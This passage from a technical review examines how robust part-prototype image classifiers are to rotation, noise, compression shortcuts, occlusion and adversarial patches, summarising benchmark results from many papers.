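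With more prototypes per class, an attacker may have to imitate several. One cell can't match two very different prototypes, because its distances to them must add up to at least the distance between them. Soria and colleagues use this relation to bound all of a cell's scores from a few known distances. If two prototypes are 1 apart, a vector halfway between them scores 1.6 against each, for a total of 3.2. A vector identical to one of them scores 9.2 and 0.7, for a total of 9.9. The attacker therefore does best to imitate each prototype in a separate cell.

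A ProtoPNet class with ten prototypes can gain up to 92 points this way, while a real bird that matched all ten as well as the woodpecker's head did would score 65. Optimising one patch to produce ten exact matches may be hard in practice, but the cap doesn't rule it out when each of the backbone's cells depends on the whole image. Duplicate prototypes, which Elhadri and colleagues found to be common, make the attack easier because one cell can match several of them at once. A small receptive field makes it harder because a patch can reach fewer cells, though a patch that reaches only four could still add nearly 37 points.

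## Part-matching models under rotation, scaling and noise

The triangle inequality limits how much a matching score can change, but only experiments can measure how much it does change when a photo is rotated, cropped or made noisy. Researchers have tested noise more often than rotation or scaling. Nauta and Seifert (2023) reviewed other researchers' tests of part-matching models in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* and described only one that rotated or cropped the photos.

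### One grebe, cropped and tilted

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) gave a ProtoPNet a photo of a black and white water bird called a western grebe, a crop of the bird's head, and the photo turned by 25°. They looked at the three prototypes that best matched each version. A crop usually changes scale too, because the software enlarges what remains to the network's input size.

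After the crop, two of the three best matches were prototypes of other species. After the rotation, one of the three was from another species, and that prototype showed background instead of a bird. In the same test with a ProtoTree, the photo followed the same path through the tree each time.

This qualitative check used one sample image and examined the matched prototypes, not the final label. ProtoPNet had a VGG19 backbone pretrained on ImageNet and scored 75.9% on the bird photos, while ProtoTree had a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and scored 82.1%. ProtoTree's steadier behaviour may therefore come from better bird features. ProtoTree's path is also a coarse measure, since it changes only if a similarity crosses the 0.5 threshold at some branch.

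Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested whether ProtoTree did better because it had seen more varied crops in training. They trained a ProtoPNet with the image changes used for ProtoTree, but this didn't improve it. Their remaining guess is that ProtoTree has about a tenth as many prototypes, so the prototypes lie further apart and a feature vector has to move further before a different prototype matches best. Other tests don't support the idea that ProtoTree is generally more robust. When Sacha and colleagues altered pixels outside the highlighted rectangle, ProtoTree lost more accuracy than any of the three other models with the same type of backbone.

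### Parts that can move

The movable parts of Deformable ProtoPNet rarely raised accuracy. Donnelly and colleagues tested seven backbones and saw clear gains only with nine-part prototypes on the two VGG networks. In all other cases, movement changed accuracy on the bird photos by −0.3 to +0.6 points. On a set of dog photos, accuracy was 86.5% with or without movement.

Those photos show natural poses, so the results don't measure performance under a controlled rotation. The predicted shifts may help little in that case, because the model computes them from the same feature map that it matches each piece against. A rotation that alters the features can also make those shifts wrong.

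Capsule networks, another part-based design, handle movement with explicit geometry. Each detected part comes with a position, a size and an angle. Suppose a face template places the mouth at position $p$ relative to the centre of the face. If the face has its centre at $c$, a size factor $s$ and a tilt $\theta$, the mouth appears at

$$x = c + s\,R_\theta\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = x - s\,R_\theta\,p,$$

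where $R_\theta$ is the rotation by $\theta$. If the mouth belongs 30 pixels below the centre and a detector finds it at normal size but turned a quarter turn clockwise, the centre must lie 30 pixels to its right. Each part "votes" for a face in this way, and the network accepts a face if the votes agree.

Nazabal, Tsagkas and Williams (2021), in *Inference for Generative Capsule Models*, tested the voting step separately from detection. They placed synthetic faces at random positions, sizes and angles and gave their method the correct parts. It assigned every part to the right face in all scenes with two or three faces, in 99.2% of those with four and in 93.7% of those with five. A simpler search that built a whole face from a single part made no errors.

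Detecting the parts was harder. Nazabal and colleagues examined an earlier capsule network that learns its own parts from handwritten digits, and found that the parts did not rotate with the digit. On a rotated 4, one learned part covered one piece of the digit at angles from 45° to 180° and a different piece from 225° round to upright. This is an illustration rather than a benchmark, but it suggests that a model can fail even when its geometry is exact, because the step that finds parts in the pixels does not respond consistently to rotation. For their own work on faces, the researchers proposed running the part detectors on rotated and resized copies of the image, which moves the problem to the detector instead of solving it in the voting.

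### Matching patches from a new viewpoint

Recent pretrained backbones may provide more stable part features. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* tests this with a method close to part matching. The researchers stored patch features from photos of objects in 15 categories, such as sofas and toy cows, and labelled each feature with the object it came from. Without further training, they then labelled each patch in photos from other camera angles using the labels of the 30 most similar stored patches.

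The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. The store held views from four camera angles between 0° and 90° in the easier test, and only the 0° view in the harder one.

| Backbone | Four stored angles | One stored angle |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
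| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

DINOv3 and DINOv2 lost less than 0.04 with a single stored angle, while TIPS lost 0.205. All seven models are pretrained vision transformers and were tested with the same matching rule, so the difference comes from their features.

In the harder test in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, scores fell fastest over the first small changes of angle and then levelled off. The test measures regions rather than class labels, but this pattern would be a problem for ProtoPNet, whose similarity score also drops fastest close to a match. The test also moves the camera around an upright object. DINOv2 did well here, but *What DINO saw* found that it performs poorly when the image itself is rotated by 90 degrees.

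### Moving a head to the stomach

The noise test by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a bird's head prototype matched its stomach, used an attack with an unusual goal. An ordinary attack tries to change the label. This one tried to change where a prototype matched. Let $g_i(x)$ be the prototype's similarity in cell $i$, $S$ the cells where it matched at first, and $S'$ the cells where the attacker wants it to match. The attack looks for the noise $\delta$ that solves

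$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\;\; \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{i\in S'} g_i(x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} g_i(x+\delta).$$

The first term raises the similarity at the stomach, and the second lowers it at the head. The condition under "max" is the limit of 8 brightness steps.

The labels stayed correct, but Hoffmann and colleagues included only photos that the model labelled correctly both with and without the noise, so the test can't measure how often such noise changes a label. The attack's formula also doesn't include the label, so the attack isn't designed to change it.

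The researchers attacked the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly labelled photos. They counted the attack on a photo as successful if at least one of the five then matched another place more strongly than its original one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photos for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 backbone and on 93.0% with ResNet-34.

In a separate test, noise of the same strength aimed at changing the predicted label cut both models' accuracy to 0.0%. Ordinary networks do about as badly against such noise. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, a standard VGG16 fell to 0.1% on CIFAR-10. This fits the view that part-matching models inherit the weakness from the backbone. But because both kinds of model score near zero, the test can't show whether the matching step adds further weakness.

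### A species mark that nobody can see

The JPEG test by Hoffmann and colleagues involves no attacker. JPEG compression shrinks photo files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces. The researchers picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and strongly compressed all training photos of those species, as could happen if a dataset combined photos from two sources. They then tested each model on photos with the same compression pattern and on the original photos.

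| Backbone of ProtoPNet | Half the species compressed in training: same pattern in test | Half the species compressed in training: original test photos | Random compression in training: same pattern in test | Random compression in training: original test photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

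The models had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species. With the clue present, the ResNet-18 version scored 80.2%, more than the 75.8% it reached after training on normal photos, because knowing whether a photo is compressed narrows the options from 200 species to 100. Without the clue, accuracy fell to 44.8%. If the model was equally accurate on both halves when the clue was present, the uncompressed species contributed about 40 points of the 44.8. The other species contributed fewer than 5 of a possible 50, so the model labelled only about 9% of their photos correctly.

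The problem wasn't visible in the prototypes. The explanation still paired a patch of bird with a similar patch of bird, but the similarity score fell when the compression was missing. The scores fell by different proportions, so different prototypes ranked highest. A person could spot ProtoTree's green leaf shortcut in the displayed prototypes, but compression traces are nearly invisible even on close inspection.

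An ordinary network would probably learn the same shortcut from the same photos, though Hoffmann and colleagues didn't train one. To remove the shortcut, they compressed each training photo with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. This closed most of the gap. ResNet-34 scored about two points lower than with normal training, while the other two backbones lost almost nothing. Compression still changed the similarity scores somewhat, but less than before.

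### Counting how often a prototype stays on its part

Individual examples can't establish how often prototypes wander. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced a stability score that uses the labelled positions of 15 body parts in the bird photos. For each photo $x$ and prototype $j$, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the strongest match. The list $o_j(x)$ has 15 entries, one per body part, with a 1 for each part inside the box and a 0 for each part outside it. They then add noise $\xi$ and check whether the list is the same:

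$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\frac{1}{|I_{c(j)}|}\sum_{x\in I_{c(j)}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\,\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of prototypes and $I_{c(j)}$ is the set of test photos of prototype $j$'s species. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that equals 51 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, which is clearly visible as grain.

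| Model | Stability, ResNet-34 | Stability, ResNet-152 | Stability, VGG-19 | Accuracy without noise, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6% | 23.2% | 19.8% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8% | 56.7% | 60.4% | 79.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0% | 53.5% | 61.5% | 81.1% |
| ProtoPool | 57.6% | 58.4% | 62.7% | 80.3% |
| TesNet | 65.4% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 72.1% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 84.0% |

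With ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's prototypes stayed on the same body parts only a little more than half the time. ProtoTree did far worse, the opposite of its result on the grebe. Both findings can be true because ProtoTree shares its prototypes between species. On many photos a prototype has no real match, and noise can easily move the best of several poor matches. The photo still takes the "absent" branch, so its path doesn't change.

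The score also has limitations. It requires the two lists to be identical, so a box that moves slightly and includes one more labelled point counts as a failure. A prototype that matches empty sky before and after the noise counts as stable, because both lists contain only zeros.

Huang and colleagues improved stability by changing both the matching step and the backbone. They first computed each class score from only that class's prototypes. With ResNet-34, this raised stability from 66.3%, the figure for their revised ProtoPNet, to 69.9%. They then added a training penalty on the backbone. Early layers preserve the locations of things in the image, so the penalty encourages the final feature map to keep the same similarities between cells as an early layer. It compares each pair's cosine similarity in the two layers and penalises differences above 0.1. This raised stability to 72.1%. Since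 each change helped, neither the backbone nor the matching step seems to be the only source of instability.

### Accuracy under random noise

*PINet*, a 2026 conference paper by Shin, Bae and colleagues, measured accuracy as well as stability, using random noise with the same standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives its results with a ResNet-34 backbone.

| Model | Birds, unmodified | Birds, with noise | Cars, unmodified | Cars, with noise |
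|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 69.4% | 88.8% | 80.2% |
| TesNet | 82.8% | 72.8% | 90.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 71.8% | 87.6% | 82.2% |
| ProtoPool | 80.3% | 72.6% | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 84.0% | 74.9% | 91.1% | 85.6% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 83.5% | 74.6% | 91.4% | 83.6% |
| PINet | 85.1% | 80.4% | 91.5% | 88.9% |

ProtoPNet lost 9.8 points on birds and PINet lost 4.7. During training, PINet also passes a blank image through the backbone and keeps activity only at positions where the real photo activates the first layer. This produces rough features that resemble those of a noisy photo. PINet matches them to a second set of prototypes and penalises differences between this set and the main one, so that the main prototypes also suit degraded features. Without the position mask, its accuracy on unmodified bird photos fell from 85.1% to 53.6%.

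Noise degraded the models' explanations more than their accuracy. Shin and colleagues also report a consistency score, the share of prototypes that match the same body part in at least 80% of their species' photos. With noise, the score for Huang's design with ResNet-34 fell by roughly half, from 70.6% to 36.2%, while accuracy fell by about a ninth. PINet's consistency fell from 70.9% to 52.1%.

ProtoPShare, which merges similar ProtoPNet prototypes so that several classes can share them, lost only 2.9 points on birds. It lost fewer points than PINet with three of the six backbones tested, but was less accurate than PINet throughout. With ResNet-152, it lost 9.1 points, one more than ProtoPNet. The loss therefore depends on the combination of backbone and matching method. Every model fine-tunes its own copy of the backbone, so the features differ even between rows with the same backbone design.

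The figures without noise also need some caution. ProtoPNet's 79.2% is exactly the accuracy Chen and colleagues originally published. If Shin and colleagues copied that figure and measured accuracy under noise on a retrained model, part of the 9.8-point loss could come from the retraining.

A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with a black-box model under the same noise. Huang and colleagues give 82.3% for an ordinary ResNet-34 on unmodified bird photos, but no figure with noise, and the PINet table compares only part-matching models. If the ordinary network also lost 9.8 points under that noise, falling to 72.5%, there would be no sign that matching parts adds any weakness. If it fell only to 80%, about three quarters of ProtoPNet's loss would need another explanation. In 2023, Nauta and Seifert listed this comparison as future research. *Interpretable but Fragile?* included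 an ordinary ResNet but didn't test pixel noise.

### Evidence of steadier models

Some results are more favourable to part matching. Nauta and Seifert report that in the ProtoPShare experiments, both ProtoPShare and ProtoPNet lost only a little accuracy even after large changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and perspective of test photos. Colour changes leave edges and shapes in place, so they are a milder test than rotation or heavy noise. Perspective changes move parts, but ProtoPNet's standard training includes geometric changes to the photos, so this tolerance may come from training rather than from matching parts.

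Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image collections, all with ResNet-50 backbones. They applied seven mild changes at once: 12.5% more brightness, contrast and saturation, a small shift in hue, 5% noise, light JPEG compression and a slight blur. PIP-Net's prototypes changed least in location and strength, and its predicted class was relatively stable. Much of this stability comes from training on pairs of altered photos, since the alterations include colour changes like those in the test.

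Removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes made the ranking of the remaining ones slightly more stable on birds and cars, but did not make the class predictions more robust. ProtoPNet was also more sensitive on ten kinds of animal than on the 200 bird species. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that an easier task lets the model rely on simple, low-level features, which small changes disturb.

Training against adversarial noise reduces the head-to-stomach problem but has a serious drawback. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two ProtoPNets on photos with noise of up to 8 brightness steps and repeated their measurements.

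| Backbone and training | Unmodified photos | Noise aimed at the label | Prototype moved by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Attackers could still move a prototype on about three photos in ten, and accuracy on unmodified photos fell by about 20 points. The gains may also be smaller than they look, because the accuracy under noise comes from a single ten-step gradient attack, and weak attacks have greatly overstated the robustness of other networks. ProtoPNet may be especially prone to this error because each prototype's score depends only on its best-matching cell, so the gradient carries no information about other cells that a little more noise could turn into a better match. The same caution applies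 to an added training penalty that, according to Nauta and Seifert, made ProtoPNet more robust to adversarial attacks.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that an attacker who controls training can manipulate the prototypes themselves.

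## Part-matching models under occlusion and patches

A ProtoPNet always takes the best match in the image for each part, so it can't record that a part is hidden, and a single false match counts in full. Some other part-based models can treat a region as "not the object", and this option seems to matter more for robustness than part matching itself.

### Models that keep only the best match

In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) compared ProtoPNet and PIP-Net with their own model, PCMNet, on photos with a covered region. A part in PCMNet can spread over many cells. The model divides each cell among several parts and the background, in shares that add up to 1, and averages each part's features over the cells that belong to it. The training program clusters these averages within each class, and the centre of each cluster becomes a "concept", such as a square headlight.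 The class scores are mostly weighted sums of the similarities between the photo's parts and these concepts.

In the occlusion test, a rectangle around the centre of each model's most active part in the clean photo hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the image. At 30%, PCMNet led ProtoPNet and PIP-Net by 7.2 points. It also led them by 3.1 to 5.7 points on uncovered photos of birds and cars, so much of the gap existed without occlusion.

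The rectangle's position depended on the model, so the three models were tested on different images. A rectangle centred on a ProtoPNet match hides the cell that produced the score, while one centred on a broad PCMNet part may leave much of that part visible. The test compares only part-based models, so it can't show whether any of them handles occlusion better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

PCMNet's steadiness probably comes from averaging each part over a wide area, some of which usually stays in view. Alehdaghi and colleagues credit its variety of parts instead, but this doesn't fit well with another of their measurements. When they deleted the single most important concept from the decision, accuracy on cars fell by 59 points for PCMNet and by about 9 for ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, so PCMNet relies more on one concept than the other two models do.

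A small disturbance can also create a false match. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested this on scans of ballot bubbles, which a classifier must label blank or filled. They trained two ProtoPNets with 20 prototypes per class, along with ordinary networks of the same two backbone designs. The noise tests on birds had no such black-box models for comparison. The table gives accuracy on 500 images, half blank and half filled, that each model had labelled correctly before the attack.

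| Attack | ResNet-20 | ProtoPNet with ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | ProtoPNet with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, found by querying the model | 81.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One pixel, made for a stand-in network | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 54.6% |
| Faint noise, found by querying the model | 0.4% | 33.4% | 49.6% | 50.0% |

The stand-in is a separate network that the researchers trained to copy the model's outputs. A pixel chosen to fool the stand-in never fooled the ordinary networks but fooled both ProtoPNets on about half the images. An accuracy of exactly 50% probably means that the attack changed the predictions for every image of one class and none of the other.

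The best-match rule could explain the difference, because average pooling would dilute the effect of one altered cell. However, the ProtoPNet with ResNet-20 did better than its counterpart against faint noise. The images are also only 40 by 50 pixels and fall into only two classes. The researchers printed the one-pixel images from the query search, scanned them and cleaned them with a denoising network. The ProtoPNets labelled at least 99.2% of them correctly, so this weakness matters mainly if an attacker can alter the digital image.

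### Allowing a region to be "not the object"

CompositionalNets replace the last layer of an ordinary network with a model of what each cell should contain. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) built them on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt backbones in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. Classification takes five steps.

1. The backbone computes the feature map, and the model scales each cell's vector $f_i$ to length 1.
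2. The model compares each vector with a dictionary of parts, for instance 512 vectors $\mu_k$ that start as cluster centres of training features. Entries respond to patterns such as the tail fin of an aeroplane or the top of a bicycle wheel. The likelihood $p(f_i\mid k)$ of the vector under part $k$ is proportional to $e^{30\,\mu_k\cdot f_i}$, so lowering the cosine similarity by 0.1 makes the vector 20 times less likely.
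3. Each class has four templates, which come to stand for different viewpoints. A template holds weights $\alpha_{i,k}$ for the parts it expects in cell $i$, and these add up to 1. The likelihood of the cell under the template is $E_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p(f_i\mid k)$.
4. An outlier model computes a rival likelihood $O_i = \max_n \sum_k \beta_{n,k}\, p(f_i\mid k)$. Its weights come from random photos without any of the objects and are the same for every cell and class. There are five sets of them, some suited to plain surfaces and others to textured ones.
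5. In each cell, the model keeps the larger likelihood. A template's score is the sum over all cells, and the class score is that of its best template:

$$s = \sum_i \log \max(E_i,\, O_i)$$

The formula leaves out a fixed weight for how likely occlusion is. An invented example, using natural logarithms, shows the effect of the choice in step 5. In a photo of a car, some cells show a car door and others show a cat covering the car. The table gives each model's weight for the part in view.

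| Cell shows | Car template | Bus template | Outlier model | Car's lead without the outlier model | Car's lead with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car door | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cat fur | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −2.3 | 0 |

Fur matches both templates poorly, but it happens to match the bus template slightly better. Without the outlier model, four cells of fur would outweigh five cells of car door. The outlier model gives both classes the same score for the fur, so the fur has no effect on the decision.

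Kortylewski and colleagues tested this on vehicles from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photos, and sorted the images by how much of the vehicle was hidden. They trained some networks only on whole vehicles, and others also on copies with occluders pasted on.

| Network and training | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, whole vehicles | 99.5% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% |
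| CompositionalNet, whole vehicles | 99.0% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| ResNeXt, pasted occluders added | 99.6% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| CompositionalNet, pasted occluders added | 99.0% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 91.8% |

Both networks have a ResNeXt backbone. The CompositionalNet did about as well under heavy occlusion when trained only on whole vehicles as when trained with occluders. The ordinary network nearly matched it, but only after training with occluders. The last column covers only 73 photos, so the remaining gap of 2.8 points there amounts to two photos.

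Part-matching models have a smaller advantage under occlusion when the objects are more varied. On 100 ImageNet classes with pasted occluders, a CompositionalNet scored 94.2% on uncovered objects and 16.0% on objects that were 60–80% hidden, while a ResNeXt trained with Cutout scored 97.1% and 10.5%. In the benchmark by Kassaw and colleagues, which consists mostly of animals, CompositionalNet was less accurate than VGG-16 even with nothing hidden.

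The templates probably explain much of this. Each one assigns particular parts to particular cells, which suits a car in a tightly cropped photo better than a cat, which can curl up. Kortylewski and colleagues expect improvements from handling animals and other objects that bend. For classification, the model also places its template at the centre of the image, so an object that is off-centre or an unusual size should fit badly.

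### Patch attacks on CompositionalNets

*Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tests CompositionalNets against two patch attacks that query the model without using its weights. The texture attack picks a piece from a ready-made set of textures and learns where to put it on each photo. The other attack searches randomly over the patch's position and pixels. The patch covered up to 10% of a vehicle photo or 1% of a traffic sign.

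The paper reports how often an attack succeeded on images that the network had labelled correctly. The accuracy under attack in this table is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

| Images and network | Clean | Texture attack | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, VGG-16 | 98.8% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Vehicles, VGG-16 trained on patches | 96.0% | 63.2% | 23.6% |
| Vehicles, CompositionalNet | 98.2% | 90.5% | 80.5% |
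| Signs, VGG-16 | 95.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| Signs, VGG-16 trained on patches | 95.5% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Signs, CompositionalNet | 61.7% | 47.1% | 34.6% |
| Signs, CompositionalNet with two additions | 93.0% | 33.1% | 22.5% |

The CompositionalNet was trained without patches, but on vehicles it did far better than the network trained with them. In one photo, the attack pasted in pictures of wheels, and the model marked them as occluders. A template that allows wheels only in certain cells can reject a wheel elsewhere, whereas a ProtoPNet would match it anywhere in the image.

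Attacks succeeded more often with larger patches and with more patches. With the total patch area fixed at 10%, the texture attack succeeded against the CompositionalNet 7.8% of the time with one patch, 24.9% with four and 49.2% with eight. A single patch covering half the image succeeded 71.8% of the time.

On traffic signs, the plain CompositionalNet confused speed-limit signs that showed different digits. Cosgrove and colleagues made two additions to fix this. They fine-tuned the backbone to predict the sign from single cells, keeping only the most confident cell, which added entries for particular digits to the dictionary. They also used the prediction of an ordinary VGG-16 whenever its confidence was at least 95%, and the CompositionalNet's prediction otherwise.

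The additions restored accuracy on clean signs but lost much of the protection. One reason is that the CompositionalNet is never used if a patch makes the ordinary network 95% confident in a wrong label. Under random search, the combined system kept only about three points more accuracy than the VGG-16 trained on patches.

These attacks don't measure what an attacker with the model's weights could do. A simple gradient attack might also overstate the model's robustness. In a cell where the outlier model beats both classes' templates, small changes shift both class scores equally, so the gradient doesn't show how to favour the wrong class. Brightness thresholds caused a similar problem for gradient attacks on MNIST. An adaptive attack would instead try to make chosen cells look like the parts in the wrong class's template, until that template beats the outlier model.

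An explanation that highlights the patch could warn a user. Baniecki and Biecek tested how well an attacker could hide this warning. They added a backdoor to a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions, so that a trigger in the image changed its prediction from benign to malignant. In the simplest version, one prototype highlighted the trigger, so an attentive user could have noticed it. In a disguised version, the explanation stayed the same when the prediction changed. The attack requires influence over the model's training, which someone with only a printed sticker doesn't have.

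### A patch made for a different classifier

Nguyen and colleagues tested their two patch-matching classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, on 50,000 ImageNet photos, each with a patch designed to make ResNet-50 predict "toaster". They also tested a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which skips the re-ranking by cells and returns the most common label among the 20 closest training images. All four classifiers use ResNet-50 features.

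| Classifier | Unmodified photos | With the patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 55.0% | 21.1 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.8% | 59.3% | 15.5 points |
| EMD-Corr | 74.9% | 59.4% | 15.5 points |
| CHM-Corr | 74.4% | 59.9% | 14.5 points |

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which matches no parts, accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It scored 4.3 points higher than ResNet-50 on the patched photos, and matching parts added only 0.1 to 0.6 points. The patch was optimised to raise the toaster score in ResNet-50's last layer. The patch can do that without making the photo's features resemble those of any real toaster, which would explain why replacing the last layer helped.

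An adaptive attack could target the shortlist as well as the re-ranking. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr re-rank only the 50 training images whose averaged vectors are closest to the photo's. If the patch shifts the photo's averaged vector far enough, few or no images of the right class make this shortlist, and re-ranking can't add any.

The attack also exploits the small number of matches that count. CHM-Corr adds up the five highest cosine similarities, so the sum can't exceed 5. Suppose the photo's five best pairs with an image of the right class average 0.8, for a total of 4.0. If a patch creates five pairs averaging 0.9 with a toaster image, the toaster image scores 4.5 and ranks higher, even if all the other cells still match the right class.

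A small patch could cause five cells to be mislabelled, since the patch that Xiang and colleagues used against ResNet-50 caused about 12 more of the 49 cells to be mislabelled. The 59% to 60% in the table therefore measures how well these classifiers perform against a patch made for another model, and an attack on the matching itself could lower it considerably.

### Faces behind masks

Patch matching has helped much more with masked faces. A face identification system compares a photo with a gallery of known people, normally by the cosine similarity of one feature vector per face. In *DeepFace-EMD*, Phan and Nguyen (2021) used this comparison to shortlist 100 gallery photos, then re-ranked them with a mix of 70% earth mover's distance between cells and 30% whole-face similarity. They did not change the networks that compute the features. The table gives the share of altered photos for which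 the top-ranked gallery photo showed the right person, for two of the three networks they tested.

| Change to the photo | ArcFace, whole face | ArcFace, re-ranked | FaceNet, whole face | FaceNet, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 96.8% | 99.9% | 77.6% | 96.7% |
| Sunglasses | 51.1% | 55.0% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Random crop, enlarged | 79.1% | 92.6% | 79.5% | 85.7% |

The researchers drew the masks and sunglasses onto the photos by computer. On a separate, harder set of masked faces, ArcFace identified 39.8% correctly without re-ranking and 48.2% with it. Retraining ArcFace with about 415,000 additional masked images raised its accuracy without re-ranking to only 41.6%.

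In the main version, each cell $q_i$ of the photo gets the weight $\max(0,\, q_i\cdot\bar g)$, where $\bar g$ is the average vector of the gallery face. Cells that show a mask resemble no face, so they get a weight near zero. Other weightings gave similar gains. On cropped faces, giving every cell the same weight scored 96.3%, compared with 96.2% for the weights above.

The way the method computes distance may also explain the gains. The cells share a fixed total weight, so a mask over half the face can account for at most half the distance. The mask is also about equally unlike every uncovered face in the gallery, so it adds a similar amount to each candidate's distance and barely affects the ranking. The outlier model in a CompositionalNet cancels an occluder's effect in much the same way.

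Faces are also easy to match by cells because the software aligns and crops each photo so that nearly every cell shows part of the face. For cropped faces, the right person was on the shortlist 98.7% of the time, so re-ranking could correct most mistakes. Applying the earth mover's distance to the whole gallery took 12 times as long as re-ranking the shortlist and was less accurate.

Re-ranking also raised ArcFace's accuracy from 93.5% to 96.6% on faces with faint adversarial noise. The noise was made to fool ordinary face comparison, so this result has the same limitation as the toaster patch result.

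### Which design choices help

TDAPNet, from Xiao and colleagues, separates the effect of using prototypes from the effect of ignoring hidden cells. It has a VGG-16 backbone and four prototypes per class, each as large as the whole feature map, and it chooses the class of the nearest prototype. An attention map $A$ gives high values to cells that are strongly active and resemble an entry in a dictionary of parts. The distance between the feature map $F$ and a prototype $P$ then counts mainly those cells:

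$$d = \tfrac12\,\|F\odot A - P\odot A\|^2$$

Plain VGG-16 averaged 81.8% accuracy over 13 conditions, which ranged from uncovered vehicles to vehicles with 60–80% hidden. Using prototypes without the attention map gave 83.5%. Adding the map raised accuracy to 92.1%, and feeding it back to an early layer, to clean up the features around the occluder, raised it to 92.8%. Most of the gain came from ignoring covered cells, while the prototypes added 1.7 points.

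An outlier model needs suitable training to work. When Kortylewski and colleagues trained a CompositionalNet only to predict labels, its average accuracy was 84.4%, barely above the 83.4% of an ordinary ResNeXt. The full version, which scored 94.1%, adds two training terms that keep the dictionary and the templates close to the features the backbone produces. Without these terms, the likelihoods are probably no longer a good measure of whether a cell looks like part of the object, so comparing them with the outlier model becomes meaningless.

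The outlier model also limits how much harm a patch can do in each cell. The likelihood under a template is at most the outlier likelihood times the largest ratio $\alpha_{i,k}/\beta_{n,k}$ over all parts. If the outlier model spread its weight evenly over 512 parts, that ratio would be at most 512. Since both classes get at least the outlier likelihood, a patch could then give a wrong class a lead of at most $\log 512$, or 6.2 points, per cell. Each cell also counts only once and only for its own place in the template, unlike in a ProtoPNet.

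Such a limit protects the label only if most cells stay clean, so the parts need to be largely independent of one another. Comparisons between feature layers give some evidence on this. With VGG-16, Kortylewski and colleagues compared features from a layer with 14 by 14 cells and receptive fields 100 pixels wide with features from a later layer with 7 by 7 cells and receptive fields 212 pixels wide. When pasted objects hid 60–80% of a vehicle, the earlier layer gave 88.1% accuracy and the later one 72.8%. With plain boxes, noise or textures as occluders, the later layer was better by one to five percentage points. With ResNeXt, the later layer was better throughout.

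Even in the earlier VGG-16 layer, which Cosgrove and colleagues used, a patch can reach too many cells for a proof of robustness. A patch covering 10% of a 224-pixel image is 71 pixels wide, and by the formula used for certified defences it can reach a square 11 cells wide, or 121 of the 196 cells. The accuracy that Cosgrove and colleagues measured therefore depends on the patch having little influence on most of those cells, and an attacker with the model's weights could try to increase that influence.
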